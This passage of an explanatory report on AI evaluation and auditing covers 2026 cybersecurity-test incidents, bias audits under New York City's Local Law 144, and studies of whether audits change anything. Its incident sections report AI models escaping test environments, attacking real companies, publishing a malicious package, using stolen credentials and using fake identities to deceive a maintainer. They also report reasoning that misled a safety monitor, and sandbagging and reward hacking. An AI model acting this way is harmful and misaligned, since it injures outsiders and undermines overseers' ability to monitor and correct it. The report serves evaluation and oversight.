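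The average effect was small. With well-known AI figures, the models were 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had predicted and 1.5 points less confident that they could solve a problem. They also gave grades that were 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale. But some individuals had much larger effects. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious if they seemed to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 14 points more likely if they seemed to come from the linguist Emily Bender.

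The researchers then compared how 24 models from several companies responded to Askell and to ordinary users. Twenty-two expressed less confidence about their own behaviour when the user was Askell, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them. In the main experiment, the models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the effect.

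None of these changes was clearly harmful, but the many safety tests that use invented people and companies could miss behaviour that appears only with real ones. An evaluator can check for this by repeating part of a test under several identities. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that they are observing it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real conversations does not help people anticipate new problems.

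### Tests that harmed outsiders

In 2026 some cybersecurity tests caused damage. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents it found, and the company discovered a fourth in August.

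In all four, Anthropic had instructed a Claude model to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network and told it that it had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the test environment, which the outside company Irregular had built, connected to the internet, and neither company had noticed.

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data |
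| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outsiders' systems after trying and failing to abandon the task |

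The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, because one supplier had built all four exercises. Buyers of such tests should check for themselves that the environment is sealed, for example by trying to reach an outside website from inside it.

Anthropic now attributes the behaviour in these incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning described the targets as simulated. It withdrew that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions,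 and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on what the model said it believed.

The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a program that reads transcripts and flags dangerous actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

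Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs and two newer models did so in about a third. These percentages are hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only when they concluded, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

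### OpenAI's advice for testing agents

In May, before these incidents became public, OpenAI published advice for outside evaluators. It focuses on agents, which use tools to work through many steps. An agent's performance depends partly on its "harness", the software that connects the model to its tools and keeps track of its work. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long cybersecurity tasks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant details available.

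OpenAI recommends that evaluators state the claim first and choose a setup to match:

| Claim | Suitable setup |
|---|---|
| A model has a certain ability | The strongest realistic combination of harness, tools and budget |
| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a common set of harnesses |
| Safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary in question, within a stated budget |

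The report should describe the setup and the budget and, where possible, the cost of each success. An attack that works only 5% of the time can still be practical. At $10 an attempt, it costs an average of $200 per success, which many criminals could afford.

Evaluators should also check for five problems:

- **Reward hacking:** the model gets credit through a shortcut.
- **Contamination:** the model has seen the answers or can look them up.
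- **Refusals:** the model declines a task that it could do.
- **Broken problems:** a task is impossible, or the scoring is wrong.
- **Sandbagging:** the model deliberately does badly.

The first two inflate a score, and the last three usually lower it. The last three are therefore the main source of false assurance in a test for dangerous abilities, because they make a capable model look harmless.

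The advice is sensible, though OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, and it asks evaluators to include its own product, Codex, as a baseline harness. The advice also leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model tends to misbehave, and Anthropic might have had warning about Mythos 5 from such a test.

### Results before and after safeguards

Developers add safeguards to a model before release, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or adding filters that block them. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should test models with and without these safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. They found that leading companies rarely did both.

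Suppose two models each complete 1% of dangerous tasks with safeguards on. Without safeguards, model A completes 60% and model B completes 2%. A report that gives only the results with safeguards makes the models look equally safe, but anyone who gets around model A's safeguards has a dangerous tool. Reporting only the results without safeguards makes model A look far more dangerous to the public than it is while its safeguards hold.

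Bowen and colleagues would require companies to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies. They also propose standard methods and minimum requirements for what companies tell the public. Both sets should come from the same tasks and budget, or readers can't tell how much of the difference is due to the safeguards.

Tests run without safeguards need better containment. Anthropic had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the tests that went wrong, as is normal when measuring a model's full ability. It later found that the filters would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth.

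### What imperfect tests still find

A flawed test can still reveal a real fault, because one confirmed failure proves that the failure is possible. But evaluators need a large, realistic sample to show that a failure is rare.

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges serious weaknesses in the setup. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had no dedicated live monitoring, and errors in some of the instructions made the task seem impossible without going outside the permitted scope. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

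The exercise can't show how often this would happen elsewhere, and AISI does not know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so the errors do not fully explain what they did. AISI had never seen a model target real people with this kind of deception, and it now plans to monitor its own tests live and limit internet access more tightly.

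## Checking the auditor and the regulator

Even a well-designed test can produce a misleading report if the auditor depends on the client, sees only what the client chooses to show, or doesn't know what to look for. Regulators are supposed to catch such reports, but their work needs checking too. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to get bias audits of certain hiring software, is a good case for studying both problems because academics have examined the audits and state officials have examined the city's enforcement.

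### What the audit must contain

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, specified the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

If the software selects applicants, the auditor calculates an impact ratio from each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor instead uses the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, so a full audit has up to 23 ratios. The rule does not require ratios for age or disability.

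A scoring rate can hide a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, 160 men and 40 women, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

The rule includes a worked example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, although there are only 12 of them. Under this law, the employer in the example could publish that figure and keep using the tool.

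Employers can keep the full report private, but the summary they post on their website each year must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown.

### How employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the rule, software does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights the software's score at 40% and two other criteria at 30% each is covered. If it changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for an interview and 33% for experience, it is no longer covered. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out, companies essentially decide for themselves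 whether their software meets the definition.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a job seeker could find out. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the software. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

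These numbers do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its use, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot identify the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit but argued in a disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

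The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants. The students also couldn't see notices that employers sent only after someone applied. Still, trained students looking for these documents usually failed to find them, so ordinary applicants are unlikely to do better.

### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports by 11 auditors. The reports contained 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit.

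In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386, or 2.3%. (They give the share above 0.8 as 96%, but nine out of 386 leaves almost 98%.) Part of the difference arises because the first figure is a share of audits and the second is a share of individual ratios. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, an audit with all 23 ratios would have a 42% chance of including at least one low ratio.

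Missing data is probably a bigger problem than the low ratios that did appear, because it kept auditors from calculating the ratios properly in many audits. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. In several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The department does not let auditors estimate the missing information.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the people left out of the calculation could change the result. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and there are 40 more applicants whose sex is unknown. The reported ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. If all 40 were women and the employer rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 140, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.21.

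With this method, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when they assumed the same mix of groups as among the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Either way, a reader should check the number of unknown applicants before looking at the ratio.

Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues read, this removed 20% of the ratios, most of them for indigenous groups.

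Some audits didn't use data from real applicants. The rule allows "test data" if the employer has too few records, and the department has set no standards for such data. About 16% of the reports used test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so such an audit would tend to produce good ratios even if the real software rejected every woman.

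Even an audit of real applicants may reveal little about the employer that posts it. Employers that use the same software can pool their data, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the software. Suppose the pool contains 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and one employer contributed 50 of each. That employer selected 20 of its men and 10 of its women, so its selection rate for women was half its rate for men, a ratio of 0.5. If the other employers selected 40% of each group, the pooled ratio is 0.995, and the employer can post that number as its bias audit result.

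Gerchick and colleagues also found what they call "silent duplicates", identical results in reports from different employers. All the duplicates were in audits by one firm, DCI Consulting Group, and all but one involved tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooled data from several employers may explain the duplicates, but readers could not tell from the reports.

### Independence from the client

An auditor needs independence, access to the system, competence and the freedom to publish. New York's rule deals mainly with independence. It bars auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the software, who work for the employer or the vendor, or who have a financial interest in either.

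The employer or vendor chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor that reports too many problems may lose the next contract to one that reports fewer. One auditor's published reports stated whether each tool had "passed" certain standards, even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which this auditor had failed a tool. This doesn't prove the auditor was lenient, because employers may not have published reports of tools that failed.

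The best evidence that payment affects honesty comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year randomised trial with 473 industrial plants. Under the usual system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. For about half the plants, the researchers and the state regulator changed three things at once:

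- The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants.

In the second year, auditors in this group also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a pollution standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

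Wright and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that auditors can submit false data when penalties depend on it. They could not determine whether this happens in New York. The trial shows that financial arrangements can corrupt an audit even when the measurement is simple, but it can't fully separate the effects of the three changes.

The comparison with AI is weak in several places. A second engineer who measures the same chimney can expect roughly the same answer, but two honest auditors can get different impact ratios by choosing different comparison groups. Software may also have changed by the time anyone rechecks it. Gujarat's regulator knew which plants needed an audit, but New York doesn't know which employers need one. And because Local Law 144 sets no limit, an employer with a bad result can avoid trouble by not publishing it, without asking the auditor to falsify anything.

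Rechecks are the easiest part to copy. A city could pick published audits at random, obtain the applicant records and have someone else repeat the calculations. It could also check whether many ratios fall just above 0.8 and very few just below, the kind of pattern that exposed the Gujarat auditors. If so, the auditors or their clients might be adjusting the analysis to reach the threshold.

### Access to the system

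An auditor can meet New York's minimum requirements without seeing the software, because the calculations need only a spreadsheet of applicants and outcomes, which the client or the vendor can prepare. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) use the law to illustrate a wider problem, in which the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

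The kind of access determines which faults an auditor can find:

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can check | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for each group | Whether the client did the division correctly | Whether the totals are right |
| A record for every applicant | The totals, other cut-off scores and smaller subgroups | Applicants whom the client left out |
| Permission to run the software | How the score changes when one input changes | How the employer uses the score |
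| Code, training data, internal records and staff | Why a disparity occurs, and whether people follow the stated procedure | Anything the client conceals or never recorded |

An employer often cannot give its auditor the last kind of access because it rents the software. According to Wright and colleagues, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's systems and training data. The city's rules apply to the employer, so an auditor who needs the vendor's cooperation has to rely on the vendor's goodwill or on the employer's contract with the vendor. An employer should therefore ask for audit access before signing that contract.

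An auditor who has only a spreadsheet can still check it against a second source. For example, if the recruitment system sent 3,000 automatic confirmations to applicants but the spreadsheet has 2,400 rows, the auditor should ask about the other 600.

### Competence and certificates

Bias auditors in New York do not need the department's approval, and the department keeps no list of approved auditors, according to its answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). In a comment on the city's page for the rule, one member of the public argued that the auditors should be regulated too.

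The published audits contain errors that a reader could find with a calculator, which suggests a need for some quality control. Under the rule's formula, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mostly to different interpretations of which groups could serve as the comparison. In other cases, the reported selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table.

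Some of the work, such as the arithmetic, needs little specialist judgement and can be done by software, but a person still has to notice when the data are wrong. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) present software that their company, Eticas.ai, built to automate the audits. They call the law's tests a minimum and list data reliability among the challenges.

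A company may instead offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for how organisations manage AI. To get one, the company must show an outside certifier that it has suitable policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own work. The certificate covers only the activities listed in its scope. The standard sets no minimum impact ratio or maximum error rate, so a company could hold the certificate and still sell hiring software that selects women at half the rate of men.

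ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, including for the competence of the people they send to inspect a company. A certifier that meets these requirements should be better at judging how a company manages AI, but it may not have tested any of the company's models, and its staff may not be able to conduct a good bias audit.

Someone relying on a certificate should check whether its scope includes the product in question, whether a national accreditation body has accredited the certifier for this standard, and when the certificate expires. For a bias audit, asking for the auditor's previous reports and recalculating a few of the ratios is more useful.

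### Freedom to publish

Under Local Law 144 the employer publishes the audit results, so the auditor can't independently make a bad result public. In a companion study to *Null Compliance*, several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to post it. Some also believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that removed a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas. They couldn't find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the software.

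An employer may have a financial reason not to publish its ratio. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost more, and a published ratio might help the plaintiffs. That risk has shrunk, but not disappeared, since the EEOC dropped disparate impact cases.

Selective publication can make a whole market look fair. Suppose 100 employers have audits, and 40 of the audits show a low ratio. If 30 of the 60 employers with good results publish them, but only four of the 40 with bad results do, the public sees 34 audits, of which about 12% show a low ratio. Every published number is correct, but the true share is 40%.

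Old results can also disappear. Some employers overwrote each audit by posting the next one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They recommend that the regulator run a public archive.

Companies can also exaggerate what an audit covered. One vendor wrote that its bias audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". But a bias audit under this law needs to cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so it can't rule out bias by age or disability. Gerchick and colleagues also found that the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group or mention whether demographic data were missing. If the results supported it, the vendor could have written that the auditor found no impact ratio below 0.8 for sex or ethnicity among a stated number of applicants.

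Another report used only test data but presented the results on a dashboard in green, yellow and red, and every result was green. An employer glancing at the dashboard might not realise that the auditor had examined no real hiring decisions.

An auditor can use its contract to guard against a client misrepresenting the audit. The contract can require the client to publish the audit summary whole or not at all, and give the auditor the right to correct false statements about the work. Without that right, the auditor may have to stay silent if the client misdescribes the audit.

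### How the city checked the audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their employer, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits and has an interest in stronger enforcement.)

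If all 17 were real violations and included the one the department found, the department had caught about 6% of them. They may not all be real, and several could involve the same company, so the figures don't show how many of the 32 broke the law. The department had taken the 32 names from lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all 32 had at least published something, so the review could not find an employer that used such software and posted nothing.

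For this review, the department could have used its formal workbook for such investigations and consulted the city's technology office, but according to the Comptroller it did neither. Its commissioner at the time had told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to make up for this (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025)).

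Enforcement depended mainly on complaints, and the commissioner testified that the department had not received a significant number. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's information line. Operators failed to direct 75% of the test calls to the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. If operators misrouted real calls at the same rate, the department would have received only a quarter of the complaints made through 311.

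Job applicants also have trouble knowing when to complain. The department asks them to give the software's name and type and to explain the suspected violation. An applicant who never received the required notice may not know that the employer used any software.

The department replied to the Comptroller that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence means little, because neither its reviews nor its complaint system was likely to reveal any. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, use the technology office's expertise, monitor whether employers repeat the audit each year, and ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without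 them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. But according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

The department has since changed its leadership and its approach. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the areas of scrutiny. It advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The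 Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The City Council has also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

These steps make a serious investigation more likely, but they don't make the audits already posted more reliable. An employer shouldn't assume a published audit is sound just because the city never objected.

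### Legal protection for outside researchers

Much of what is known about Local Law 144 comes from people not hired by the employers or the city. They could study published documents without much legal risk, but testing the software is riskier. A direct way to check a hiring tool is to submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in a name or a date of birth, but this can break a website's terms of use, which often ban false accounts. Wright and colleagues told their students not to submit any applications, to protect them from adverse consequences, so the team missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

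In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers who wanted to test hiring websites with fictitious profiles asked a federal court in Washington whether they could be prosecuted under the main US computer crime law. The court concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms of use is not by itself a crime under that law. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing for breach of contract.

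*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies voluntarily promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith. Such a promise would need clear conditions, such as requiring researchers to protect users' data and report dangerous flaws to the company before publishing them. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise or decide for itself what counts as good faith. Researchers would be safer with legal protection that applied whether or not the company liked their findings.

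## Measuring whether the tools change anything

Even a valid tool used by an honest auditor may leave the AI system unchanged. To find out whether a tool has any effect, an evaluator has to distinguish four results, illustrated below with an imaginary fairness tool.

| Result | Evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People find it usable | Nine of 10 data scientists complete a practice task | They never open it again |
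| People use it | 300 teams run it before launch | They file the report and launch anyway |
| They change the system | A team corrects its training data after a bad result | The correction fails once the system is live |
| The people affected are better off | Fewer people are wrongly refused a benefit | Something else caused the improvement |

Evaluators can test a tool's usability in an afternoon with a few volunteers, but to show a benefit they need data on real decisions and a way to estimate what would have happened without the tool.

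### Why most studies stop at usability and use

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, read 37 publications about 27 tools, which they chose for variety from a list of 243. They call a tool effective only if using it causes the intended outcome.

Only four of the publications directly discussed effectiveness. Two studied "initial effectiveness", one by trying a workshop guide in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. A third claimed that its guide had affected society, and the fourth noted that usability measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

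A typical evaluation gave one person the tool and a public dataset, such as US census records from 1994. In four publications, all the participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Such studies can show that a data scientist is able to find a fairness problem, but at work the same person may have no authority to delay a launch. One study told participants that they were the decision-maker for their team, so they didn't have to persuade anyone.

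Evidence of use was also limited. Makers seldom publish how many people use a tool, so Berman and colleagues relied on signs such as citations and copies of the code. They found no evidence of use for seven of the 27 tools. Their search ended in 2022 and covered only public documents, so companies may have better unpublished studies.

Making a tool easier to use can make it less effective. Many of these tools are meant to interrupt the usual way of working, yet their designers promise that the tools will fit into it with little or no extra code. If a company cuts a checklist from 40 questions to 10, staff will probably like it better, but one of the removed questions might have stopped a bad project.

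Kuehnert and colleagues counted 82 of 226 tools as validated, but the makers of some of these probably tested only usability, so even fewer have shown that their tool has an effect. Only about eight of the 82 address affected communities, and those mostly help after a system has launched, when the harm may already have happened. One is a browser extension that shows users which groups might be targeting them with political advertisements.

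*Connecting AI Ethics Evaluations to System Attributes, Hazards, and Harms* (2025) reviewed nearly 800 measures and found that most assess a model or its output, and that many are disconnected from where people experience harm. Assessing only the model can miss harm because staff do not all respond to a score in the same way. Kuehnert and colleagues cite research on a child abuse hotline in which call workers made different decisions from the same algorithmic output. Even if a model scored two groups of families fairly, staff could still investigate one group more often.

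### Whether AI companies respond to outside findings

Outsiders can search a developer's announcements for changes to its system. Stephen Casper and colleagues did this for frontier models in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, containing 1,120 separate findings.

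Most of the findings fell outside the main question, so the researchers kept only the 211 that reported a problem with an identifiable model or developer and that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company.

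A measure counted as a response only if the company documented it specifically, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Without that attribution, outsiders can't tell whether an evaluation prompted a change or the company had already planned it. But this definition could miss many real fixes. A company might keep a fix quiet to avoid showing attackers where the weakness was, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the people who found the problem.

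The 86% therefore measures how often public evidence is missing. If companies had fixed half of the 154 problems without disclosing it, the share of significant findings without a fix would be 43%. The public record can't show whether that guess is too generous. A documented response to the other 25 findings doesn't prove much either, since a safeguard can fail.

The Belfer Center researchers documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action that a company must obey. They conclude that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying the fixes, like those for food, drugs and finance.

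An evaluator can find out whether a system's behaviour has changed by running the same test on the next version, even if the company announces nothing.

### The face classifiers that improved

The best-known example of such a retest concerns software that labels faces in photographs as male or female. In May 2017 an audit called Gender Shades tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++. All three products made the most errors on women with darker skin. The auditors sent the companies their results in December 2017, then published the results and named the companies in February 2018.

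All three companies released new versions. IBM took 66 days from the first notice, Microsoft 189 and Megvii 190. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested these versions in August 2018 on the same set of photographs, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between worst and best subgroup, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
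|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | – |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | – |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three companies the audit had named. In August 2018, products from two companies it had not named, Amazon and Kairos, still mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of these women, respectively.

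The timing and pattern of the improvements both suggest that the audit had an effect, since the companies improved most where it had found the worst errors. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested their products on these photographs in 2017, so the study can't show whether they were also improving, or how fast. Their error rates in 2018 were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. Less pressure to improve might explain this, but Amazon and Kairos may simply have started with higher error rates.

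Raji and Buolamwini also chose the comparison companies non-randomly, picking Amazon after news that police were using its software and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit. The audit had therefore already influenced Kairos to some degree, which should not be true of a comparison group.

The error rates also leave out photographs in which the software found no face. Suppose a product mislabels 20 of 100 faces, and its next version fails to detect 10 of those 20. The error rate would drop from 20% to 11% (10 of 90), even though the new version labels no more faces correctly. A retest should also report the number of undetected faces. However, the companies had not received the test photographs, so they could not have trained their products on them directly.

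Even a real improvement in accuracy does not by itself benefit anyone. The retest did not track how customers used the software. A more accurate classifier might spare some people an insulting mistake, or it might lead more organisations to scan faces.

Naming companies is probably not enough, because the 211 findings in Casper's study also concerned identifiable models or developers. Gender Shades had the further advantage of testing several competitors at once and giving each a figure that customers could easily compare. Raji and Buolamwini think this put pressure on every company as soon as one reacted. The fault was also fairly easy to measure again, which is harder to do for something like a model's willingness to deceive.

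### Amsterdam's welfare trial

Amsterdam's city government built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. It found a bias in the model, corrected it, and then checked what happened to real applicants. The city's written aims were to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model and its results in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

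The city took more care than most. It chose a type of model that people can read directly, with 15 inputs that did not include gender or ethnicity. It also brought in academics and consultants, and sought the views of a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

The city's main fairness measure was the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The city had good reason to choose this measure, because an unnecessary investigation is itself a harm. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes.

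The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

The developers then reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones among past cases that had deserved investigation, and did the opposite among cases that had not. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data. When they tested the new model, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags, but the disparity for full-time parents had grown. The city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register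 listed its bias analysis among the advantages of the new approach.

From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. Bias returned, mostly in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations mostly went up, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than under the old process. In late November the city announced it would shelve the project.

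The training data plausibly explains part of the failure. More than half of its cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people, and Lighthouse thinks the city could have corrected this by raising the score at which the model flagged an application. Lighthouse found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

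The pilot's design was also flawed because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no human decisions from the same months to compare with. This comparison would have been especially useful because, in the earlier data, the caseworkers too had wrongly investigated women more often than men, and applicants who seemed Dutch more often than others. The city therefore can't say whether the model was worse on these measures than the people it replaced, or by how much.

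Chance could also have played a part. If 500 men and 500 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 50 of the men and 61 of the women, the gap would be 22% but only about 1.1 times its standard error. With 10 times as many people and the same rates, the gap would be 3.5 times its standard error, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so its staff ran Lighthouse's tests and returned the totals. The staff could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers.

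The bias tests and the pilot both led to changes. The developers altered the model because of the first test results. Tests of the corrected model, taken alone, would have suggested that the city had largely solved the problem of bias by nationality. But in the pilot the model was neither fair nor effective, according to the account republished by the Pulitzer Center, and the city stopped using it because of those results. Applicants were spared further wrongful investigations by this model because the city had kept measuring after the launch.

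### Study designs that could show an effect

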